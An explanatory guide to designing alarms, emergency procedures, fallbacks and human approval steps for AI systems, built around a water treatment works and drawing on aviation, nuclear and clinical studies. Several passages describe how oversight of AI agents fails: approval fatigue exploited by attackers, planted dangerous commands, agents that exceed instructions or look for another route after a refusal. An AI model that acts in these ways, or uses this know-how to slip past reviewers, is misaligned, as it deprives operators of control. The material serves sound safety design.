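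Rationalisation can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold. The team at the works could reserve alarms for the 192 actions that set a dose and send all other flags to a log, which the engineer reads each morning. If the day's unsafe action is a dose, the original monitor would then give about two false alarms a day, and a third of its alarms would be real. However, some intrusions, such as copying the works' records to an outside address, may go unnoticed until morning. The team might keep alarms for a few of these. For example, a first connection to an unknown address is rare in normal running, so an alarm for it would produce few false alarms.

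One unsafe action a day is also a pessimistic assumption. If one occurred every hundred days, about one in 2,100 of the original monitor's alarms would be real, or about one in 210 with the lower rate of false flags. Nobody can expect an operator to stay alert to such an alarm for years. For events this rare, the works depends more on the dose limits in the pump controllers, which apply whether or not anyone responds to the alarm.

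### An alarm that stops for the wrong reason

Operators also draw conclusions when an alarm goes quiet. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and falling.

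The stall warning depended on vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. The vanes are unreliable in very weak airflow, so the aircraft's computers rejected their readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the measured speed rose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

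The French accident investigators' final report, published in 2012, concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The investigators could not establish how much the warning's stopping and starting contributed, because the crew had also not responded during the 54 seconds when it sounded continuously, and had lost confidence in their instruments. They still recommended that regulators review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

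The designers had sensible grounds for rejecting doubtful readings, but a rejected reading silenced the cockpit warning just as a safe one did. The works could easily have the same flaw. If the software discarded any cloudiness reading above the sensor's range, a worsening flood would push the reading past that limit, and the alarm for cloudy river water would clear at the height of the flood.

The engineer prevents this by letting an alarm clear only when a valid reading has returned to the normal range. If the reading becomes invalid while the alarm is active, the alarm stays on and its text changes to "Cloudiness reading lost. Last valid reading high and rising." Similarly, if the security monitor loses the data it needs to check the AI's actions, the screen shows "Monitor cannot check the AI" instead of showing no alarm.

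### Writing the message

An alarm has to make sense to an operator who was thinking about something else. If the AI at a water treatment works raises the coagulant dose for the fourth time in an hour, "AI-MON 417 DOSE ANOMALY SEV 2" would be a poor message. The operator would have to look up the code and would still not know which chemical it concerned. "Anomaly" means only that the monitor found something unusual, and either a flood or a muddy sensor could be the cause.

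A better message for the same event would give four things:

- State: "02:00. AI acting within limits has raised coagulant from 26 to 34 mg per litre since 01:00. Only one sensor shows the river getting cloudier."
- Consequence: "If that sensor is wrong, cloudy water may reach the filters from 03:15."
- First action: "Test river water at the bench (10 minutes)."
- Owner: "Control-room operator decides. You may cut off the AI without asking."

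The alarm message gives no cause, because a wrong guess could lead the operator to misuse the cut-off. The first action is safe whether the cause is a flood or a muddy sensor, and its result shows the operator which it is. The written procedure then covers what to do in each case.

Naming an owner in the alarm matters most when it reaches several people. If the operator, the engineer and the supplier all receive the same text, each can reasonably assume that one of the others is dealing with it. The engineer's copy would therefore appear only after the operator had acknowledged the alarm, and it would say "For information: the operator is responding". If the operator did not acknowledge the alarm within five minutes, the engineer's phone would ring with the message "No response from the control room. Call the operator now."

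Ordinary software should fill in the message from a fixed template, taking the dose from the pump controllers and the times from the process engineer's figures. A language model could write more fluently, but its wording might vary from night to night and it could include a plausible cause that nobody had checked. With a template, the operator finds the first action in the same place every time, and the team can review every possible message before the alarm goes into service.

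## Writing procedures for the safe next action

The night alarm at the works has one safe first action, a bench test of the river water. The next action depends on the result, and the operator may be tired, alone and unsure what is wrong. The engineer therefore has to work out beforehand which actions are safe in which conditions, and write them down so that an operator in that state can follow them.

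### Why stopping the AI may not be safe

Switching off a chatbot usually ends any harm it was doing, but a physical process continues after the AI system controlling it is switched off. At a water treatment works, for example, river water keeps flowing in, and a person or another system still has to set the chemical doses.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 stopped MCAS, the software that was pushing their aircraft's nose down, by cutting the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The manual fallback was to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they were not strong enough to turn the wheel. After they switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed.

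When an automated insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, it typically doesn't stop but returns to delivering insulin at a steady rate that the doctor and patient chose in advance, because a patient who gets no insulin can soon become dangerously ill.

Stopping an AI halfway through a task can also leave things worse than finishing it or never starting. Suppose the supplier's coding agent is replacing the password that the pump controllers use to send readings to the control room. If the supplier's engineer presses stop after the agent has changed the password on the server but not on the controllers, the readings disappear from the operator's screen.

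If the agent is merely slow or clumsy, the engineer should let it continue until it reaches a point where everything works. If an intruder is directing it, the engineer should stop it immediately and repair the damage afterwards. The interface therefore needs two commands, "Stop after this task" and "Stop now", and "Stop now" should list what it will leave unfinished.

The safe state at the works also depends on the conditions:

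| Condition | Safe state | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| River steady, AI following a muddy sensor | AI cut off, fallback keeping the last dose that a bench test supported | Until the river changes |
| Flood, AI's readings match the bench tests | AI in control within its limits | While the tests continue to match |
| Flood, AI or its sensors in doubt | AI cut off, operator adjusting the fallback's ratio after each bench test | While the operator can keep testing |
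| Treated water in doubt, reservoir full | Reservoir valve closed | About eight hours |
| Treated water in doubt, reservoir a quarter full | Reservoir valve closed, engineer arranging another supply | About two hours |

An operator who cannot tell which row applies should assume the water is doubtful and close the valve, which sends the treated water to waste.

### From a hold to a shutdown

The operator can take control away from the AI by degrees. The options below run from the mildest to the most severe.

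| Option | What happens | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The doses stay where they are and the AI only advises | Immediate and easy to reverse | The doses become wrong if the river changes |
| Limit authority | The AI asks before every change, or works within a narrower range | Keeps the AI's forecasts | The operator has to judge requests from a system in doubt |
| Pause | The AI finishes or abandons its current task and starts no others | Gives people time to examine an agent's work | May leave a task half done |
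| Revert to simpler automation | The fallback controller sets the doses | Predictable, and independent of the model | Ignores cloudiness |
| Go manual | The operator sets each pump | Works when both controllers are suspect | Takes the operator's full attention and needs practice |
| Shut down | Treatment stops | Ends any harm from the process itself | The town eventually runs out of water |

An option is more severe if it takes away more of normal operation, but that does not necessarily make it safer. In a flood, the fallback may treat the water worse than an AI that has to ask before each change. A shutdown on a hot day with a low reservoir could leave the town without water for drinking or fighting fires.

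An operator who knows what is wrong can choose the mildest option that removes the danger. If the AI has misjudged one dose, a hold is enough. If an intruder may be controlling the AI, a limit helps only if something outside the AI enforces it, as the pump controllers do at the works. The operator can also close the reservoir valve with any of these options.

### Deciding in advance when to leave the AI

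CISA and its partner agencies ask the owners of essential services to make many of these choices before an incident. Their December 2025 guidance calls for:

- a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to repair the system or restore it from a backup;
- thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance limits;
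- a way for every AI-enabled process to revert to traditional automation or manual control;
- instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, as part of existing safety and incident procedures;
- incident plans that cover both attacks on the AI and its failure without an attacker.

The agencies also recommend contracts that let the customer control when AI features are on or off. They warn that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

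At the works, the known good state would include the last model version that passed its tests, the settings it ran with, and a record of doses that produced clean water in different river conditions. An operator who has lost confidence in the AI can look up a dose for river conditions like tonight's. The engineer also sets a threshold. If two bench tests in a row differ from the AI's cloudiness reading by more than a fifth, the operator cuts off the AI without having to find out why they differ.

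The guidance is voluntary, gives no figures for such thresholds, and leaves each owner to work out whether the fallback suits the conditions in which the AI is likely to fail. Heavy rain can both cover a sensor in mud and bring a real flood, so the instruction at the works is to cut off the AI and then set the fallback's ratio from the latest bench test.

Returning control to the AI needs a stricter threshold than taking it away, for the same reason an alarm needs a deadband. Otherwise control might switch back and forth all night as the readings drift in and out of agreement. The engineer requires a full day of matching readings and a known cause for the earlier disagreement before the AI resumes control of the pumps.

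### Protecting vital functions before finding the cause

Thresholds only cover problems that somebody anticipated. The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island is a useful model for handling unanticipated ones. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that human errors in responding to it had made it much worse.

The procedures had added to the difficulty. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis was little help if the equipment named in the procedure was broken or unavailable. Engineers call such procedures event-based because each deals with a particular event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and a crew misled by a valve light could easily choose the wrong one.

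Symptom-based procedures replaced them. The crew first checks a short list of vital functions in a fixed order. In a widely used version for pressurised-water reactors, the first three checks are that the chain reaction has stopped, that the core is covered and cool, and that heat has somewhere to go. The other three cover the reactor vessel, the containment building and the amount of cooling water. Each check has its own readings and remedy. At Three Mile Island, the temperature and pressure showed that the cooling water was at boiling point. A symptom-based procedure would therefore have required the crew to keep the emergency water flowing, even if they still believed the valve was shut.

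According to *Task HF4* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the NRC required every plant in December 1982 to submit a package for upgrading its emergency procedures, and began auditing the results in 1984. The approach spread to other countries. EDF Energy, for example, bases its emergency procedures on a "State Oriented Approach". According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Development and Review of Plant Specific Emergency Operating Procedures* (2006), such procedures are essential for maintaining the fundamental safety functions and preventing damage to the core.

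In the procedures described in another IAEA document, operators first confirm that the automatic safety systems have worked, then follow a fixed series of questions to select a procedure. That procedure takes the plant to a lasting safe condition, up to the point where experts may step in. The crew can still look for the cause, but the reactor's safety no longer depends on finding it quickly.

This approach suits AI because an event-based procedure needs a list of events, and nobody can list all the ways in which a learned model might fail. The engineer at the works can, however, list what has to stay true of the water, and turns this into four questions for the operator to answer in order:

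1. Is the water leaving the contact tank properly disinfected? If not, or if there is any doubt, close the reservoir valve.
2. Is either chemical approaching a harmful level? If so, close the valve and stop that pump by hand.
3. Does a bench test support the coagulant dose? If not, cut off the AI and set the fallback's ratio from the test.
4. Does the reservoir hold at least four hours' supply? If not, call the engineer now.

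The operator waits until then to investigate whether the cause is mud, a flood, a faulty model or an intruder. A false reading can mislead a symptom-based procedure too, because the answers depend on the readings. The third question therefore relies on a bench test.

The method is harder to apply to a coding agent. The vital functions are easy to name: keeping the live service running, the data intact and the secrets confidential. But a reactor has a gauge for each of its functions, while a company may not discover for weeks that an agent has deleted or copied something. If the user suspects trouble, the equivalent of closing the reservoir valve is to remove the agent's permission to write files and make outside connections, while keeping the record of what it has done.

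### What pilots memorise and what they read

Even four questions may take too long when someone has to act immediately. Airlines therefore divide emergency actions into two groups. Pilots first perform memory items, without looking anything up. They then work through a read-and-do checklist, carrying out each step before reading the next.

If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots may have less than a minute before lack of oxygen impairs them, so putting on their masks is a memory item. They should usually shut down a failed engine slowly, with both pilots confirming which engine they mean, because crews in a hurry have shut down the healthy one.

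People under stress forget steps and mix up their order, so memory items need to be few and simple. They should also be safe if the pilot has misjudged the situation. Boeing relied on a memory item when it assumed that pilots facing a false activation of MCAS would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself, and cut the power to it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not adequately considered how other alarms set off by the same faulty sensor would affect the pilots' response. A memory item that begins with a diagnosis, like an event-based procedure, depends on that diagnosis being correct.

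Checklists also have to fit the time available. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York, and the captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone on board survived. The checklist for losing both engines assumed a failure at high altitude, when there would be much more time, and the crew completed only part of it. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before that step on the list, which kept the electrical systems powered. A designer should put the most urgent steps first and leave a trained operator free to take one early.

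Medicine has the clearest experimental evidence that emergency checklists help. In a 2013 study, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises. The teams missed 6 per cent of the essential steps when they had checklists for these crises and 23 per cent when they worked from memory. In a real emergency, a team might not think to reach for the list, so this result is probably closer to the maximum benefit than to the usual one.

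Studies of the checklists that surgical teams use in every operation have had mixed results. A 2009 study found that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's version. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths or complications after they adopted checklists. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. The contrast is still a reason not to count a checklist as a safeguard merely because a site has issued one.

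### A time budget for weak chlorine

The engineer needs to know how many minutes operators have to respond before deciding what they should memorise. Suppose a new delivery of chlorine solution is half as strong as its label states. The AI works out the pump speed from the label, so the water gets half the chlorine it needs. The flow meter cannot detect this, and the outlet alarm sounds too late to keep the first underdosed water out of the reservoir.

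The engineer therefore adds a chlorine sensor at the point in the tank that water reaches 28 minutes after dosing. The water takes another 12 minutes to reach the outlet, so the operator has that long after the alarm to close the reservoir valve.

The table shows how three versions of the procedure would use that time. In the first, the operator diagnoses the problem and then acts. In the second, the operator also has to get the engineer's consent by phone. In the third, the engineer has authorised the operator in advance to close the valve as soon as this alarm sounds.

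| Minutes needed to | Diagnose, then act | Diagnose, call, then act | Act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Understand the problem | 4 | 4 | Afterwards |
| Decide what to do | 2 | 2 | Already decided |
| Call the engineer | None | 3 | Afterwards |
| Close the valve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **13** | **4** |
| **Time to spare** | **2** | **1 minute late** | **8** |

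A three-minute call is quick for someone who was asleep, but it uses up the whole margin and lets a minute of possibly unsafe water into the reservoir. Closing the valve first is six minutes faster than diagnosing the problem first, and nine minutes faster than diagnosing it and then calling. The operator still has to understand the problem, but can do so with the valve closed and up to eight hours of stored water available.

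These figures are estimates, and the engineer should check them against slow responses as well as typical ones. If the operator is outside cleaning a sensor and takes six minutes to notice the alarm, the first version takes 13 minutes and fails, while the third takes seven. If even the third version were too slow, the valve would have to close automatically. Designers of many nuclear plants apply a similar rule and require automatic systems to keep the reactor safe for the first 30 minutes without action by the crew.

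An action is suitable for authorising in advance if it is quick, easy to reverse and safe whatever the cause. Closing the valve meets all three conditions while the reservoir is reasonably full. Cutting off the AI would be a poor choice here because the fallback would keep pumping the same weak solution.

Operators at the works memorize only the valve closure, as "Water in doubt, close the valve." They follow the remaining steps from a read-and-do card. Many nuclear emergency procedures have two columns. The first lists each action and its expected result, and the second lists what to do if that result does not appear. This format addresses Lochbaum's complaint about procedures that were little help when equipment failed.

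| Action and expected result | If the result does not appear |
|---|---|
| 1. Close the reservoir valve (from memory). Flow into the reservoir falls to zero. | Close the hand valve beside it. |
| 2. Switch the AI to Advise. The screen confirms that the pump controllers are rejecting its commands. | Use the cut-off switch. |
| 3. Call the engineer. | Leave a message and go on to step 4. |
| 4. Test a sample from the contact tank. It shows low chlorine. | Keep the valve closed and ask the engineer to check the sensor. |
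| 5. Connect the spare chlorine tank. The reading at the new sensor recovers in about half an hour. | Set the pump by hand and test the water again. |
| 6. Test the water at the outlet twice, ten minutes apart. If both tests are normal, open the valve. | Keep the valve closed and have the engineer arrange another supply. |

Step 2 prevents a further mistake. If the AI had responded to the low reading by speeding up the pump, connecting a full-strength solution could cause an overdose.

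### Putting the procedure on a screen

Software can keep the operator's place in a procedure and show the relevant readings beside each step. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* with 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects. Each student dealt with a burst tube in a simulated steam generator three times, once with a paper procedure, once with an electronic copy that had links between sections, and once with a computer-based version that also displayed the readings for each step.

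The students performed best and reported the lowest workload with the computer-based version. But when the researchers froze the simulation and asked about the plant, students using that version had the lowest awareness scores. They had noticed less and were worse at predicting what would happen next, although their understanding of the plant did not differ significantly. Qing and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on the screen showing the procedure and neglected the other three.

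The students worked alone after three hours' training, so the result may not hold for experienced crews. In Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study, licensed crews became more aware as more of their procedures were automated, although critics doubt the study's measure of awareness. The two results don't establish whether a computerised procedure would make a trained operator less aware, but they give designers reason to check.

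Software can also carry out the steps. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), again with students, compared a system that acted when the student directed it to with one that went ahead by itself unless the student intervened. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but the students felt more hurried when the system went ahead by itself, rating the time pressure at 28 out of 100 compared with 19.

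The engineer at the works displays the card on the main screen, with the current chlorine reading and reservoir level beside each step. The operator carries out each step and ticks it off. A paper copy hangs by the desk because a fault or intruder that affects the AI might also disable the screen.

### Whether people can still do the work by hand

Several of these steps work only if the operator can choose a dose and run a pump without the AI. CISA and its partners share Bainbridge's concern that such skills fade, and recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Recent evidence on how quickly such skills fade comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

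*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the AI was active only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

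The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The largest falls were at the centres with the highest initial rates, and those rates might partly have returned to normal after an unusually good period. The doctors also knew when the AI was off.

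With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, but the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

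A later trial in Norway did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

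The trial and the Polish study measured different things, so the trial does not refute the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The trial's measure also left out the smallest growths. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so those doctors may never have come to rely on it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both studies, told Scientific American that the effect needs more research and has no established remedy.

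Even a temporary loss of skill matters for a security control, because an operator who has to take over at night needs the skill within minutes and cannot spend weeks working without the AI to regain it. Looking for growths on a screen is also a different skill from controlling a chemical dose, so the size of the fall in Poland does not predict what would happen at a water works.

The Polish result raises a doubt about practice days. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without it, so they were getting plenty of unaided practice when their detection rate fell. If five operators at the works share the weekly practice day equally, each gets one about every five weeks, usually with a calm river and the engineer nearby. This gives them some protection against forgetting how to set a dose but prepares them poorly for a flood at night.

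The engineer therefore adds a drill every three months. The operator works alone from recorded readings of a past flood, with the AI's recommendations hidden, and the engineer compares the operator's doses with those that kept the water clear. Once a month, on a separate day, with the reservoir full and its valve closed, the operator uses the real cut-off switch and runs each pump by hand for an hour. This tests the equipment as well as the operator, and could reveal that a pump's manual control has seized or that the fallback still has a ratio somebody set for clear midsummer water.

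## Asking a person to approve an action

Fallbacks and manual skill limit the harm after an AI has gone wrong. An approval step can prevent the harm, but only when the person refuses a harmful action that would otherwise have gone ahead; if they approve every request, the step only adds delay.

Suppose the AI at the works asks to raise the chlorine dose by a third. To refuse correctly, the operator needs to know what will change, whether any evidence besides the AI's own readings supports the change, and whether it is part of the job the engineer gave the AI. The operator also needs to know what a refusal will do, because refusing is not always the cautious choice. If the chlorine solution has weakened, for example, keeping the old dose lets bacteria through.

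### Why harmless requests teach people to accept

If one approval request in a thousand is harmful, a person who reads every request carefully may find nothing wrong for weeks. Approving them all unread would give the same result 999 times out of 1,000, and faster. False alarms wear people down in a similar way, but an approval request also holds up the work until somebody answers it.

Hospitals have long experience of this, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Clinicians can have good reason to override an alert, since many are unhelpful. In a 2014 study of about 157,000 alerts, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden roughly half. Reviewers checked a sample of patients' records and judged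 53 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The figure was 92 per cent for allergy alerts but 12 per cent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function, so clinicians were dismissing useful warnings along with useless ones. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones.

Part of the effect is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed people security warnings in a scanner, and activity in visual areas of the brain dropped at the second viewing. In a later three-week field experiment, members of the same group found that people heeded warnings about phone apps less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing.

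People don't ignore every warning, however. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious sites. They clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, but those warnings often appeared on harmless sites.

An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue. In 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that target AI agents and are designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. When a burst of requests arrives, the system should therefore pause the AI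 and alert the operator instead of lengthening the operator's queue.

### How often people approve what coding agents ask

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, so they push back on some kinds of request. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review requests, because most of the commands are probably safe.

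In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

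Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may guard their own projects more carefully. But low stakes do not easily explain why refusals fell during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval,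 and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, as did those working on safety-critical systems. These self-reports do not establish causes, but they give little support to the idea that awareness training will make people review actions more closely.

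Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users, according to a Blockchain News report on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users also let it approve its own actions in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to correct a poor approach, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

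### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how people oversee an AI agent on web pages built to mislead. Each of the 16 pages contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data or a false claim that time is running out. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

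People overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation more often on ten pages and less often on two. On the other four pages, everyone avoided it in both conditions.

| Manipulative design | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
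| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Overseeing an agent made participants more cautious but no better at noticing manipulation. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms. When asked, they said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66 per cent of cases when overseeing the agent and 59 per cent when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen and missed the rest of the page. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices.

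Only about a dozen people or fewer saw each page in each condition. The agent had stopped to ask for confirmation on five of the pages, including the one with the pre-ticked box, so oversight may not fully explain the results. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them directly, which suggests that people read requests when there are few. The session lasted only an hour, so it is unclear whether they would still do so after a month.

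### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues believe the harm goes beyond inattention because present agent designs weaken the attention, judgement and skill that oversight needs. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could produce agents whose requests are even easier to approve without thought.

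The evidence supports parts of this argument. Refusals fell within a session in the experiment with planted commands, and people dismissed repeated alerts in the hospital studies. Neither finding shows that months of approving requests make a person permanently worse at judging them. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of it in a deployed agent. They propose six kinds of remedy, some of which the works already uses.

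| Remedy | Example at the works |
|---|---|
| Friction that makes people think | The operator chooses a dose before seeing the AI's |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | The AI groups related changes into one request |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The engineer plants a wrong request to see whether the operator refuses it |
| Training and practice | Operators set doses without the AI and learn which errors to expect |
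| Breaks and rotation | The operator alternates between reviewing requests and testing water |
| Better-designed jobs | Managers do not reward quick approvals |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance. A reviewer who knows that managers count refusals may try to look careful by refusing harmless requests.

One of the three opposing views they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. Experienced users interrupt more often, which gives some support to the case for adaptation, but nobody has shown that those interruptions catch the dangerous actions.

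Some people expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can mislead and that no display can remove the fatigue of a long session. Others expect better-aligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour matches what people want, to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. Better alignment also would not protect an AI that an intruder is feeding false data.

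### Which actions need approval

A designer can reserve approval requests for actions that are hard to reverse, damaging if wrong, or outside the agreed scope of the work. Disclosing information counts as irreversible, since nobody can take back a password once an outsider has it. Small changes also need a cumulative limit, because otherwise the AI at the works could reach a dangerous dose through ten changes that were each too small to need approval.

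Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review and reverse the edits. A separate model checks most other actions, including commands and connections to outside services. It blocks actions that would destroy data, weaken security, rely on something untrusted or affect other people's work, unless the user has clearly authorised them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

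The check still let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. Usually it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the check is not a substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

Letting users set standing rules for an AI can protect them less than asking them to approve each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. People who approved every action individually blocked 60 per cent of the unauthorised actions. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. They had chosen "ask"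 for 81 per cent of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions the assistant asked about. The study was small and assigned people to groups only partly at random, but it suggests that people sometimes choose "ask" to put off a decision. The engineer at the works should therefore decide what the AI may never do, such as changing the security monitor's settings, and have software separate from the AI enforce those limits.

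If an agent keeps making harmless requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends correcting the agent's permissions before training a reviewer to approve them. For example, an agent that keeps asking to write temporary files can have its own folder for them.

### What the request should show

The request, like the display of an agent's actions, should describe the exact action and not the plan. For the chlorine change, it might read:

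- Action: "Raise chlorine from 2.0 to 2.7 mg per litre at 14:20."
- Target: "Chlorine pump, live supply to the town."
- Effect: "Stronger dose reaches the tank outlet at 15:00."
- Evidence: "Chlorine reading has fallen since 13:30. Last bench test 12:00, normal."
- Way back: "You can lower the dose at any time. Water already dosed keeps the extra chlorine."
- If you refuse or do not answer: "Dose stays at 2.0. Engineer's phone rings at 14:25."

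An operator who can see that the bench test is old knows to run another before deciding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. Tang and colleagues would show the operator what the agent inspected and which alternatives it considered, because without such evidence a confirmation becomes a "blind approval".

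An approval should cover only the action on the screen. If the AI changes the dose or the target, or the readings change materially before it acts, it has to ask again. A refusal should cover more than the specific command, because agents are designed to look for another route after somebody denies a request, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. An agent refused permission to delete a file might overwrite it with a blank one, so the software should also block other actions that would have the same effect.

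### Friction, a second reviewer and silence

An extra approval step helps when it makes the reviewer think about the decision. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think, for example by having them make their own choice before seeing the advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least. An "Are you sure?" box on every request doesn't require that thought, and people soon learn to click through it. An organization can reserve the extra effort for the few requests where a mistake would be serious.

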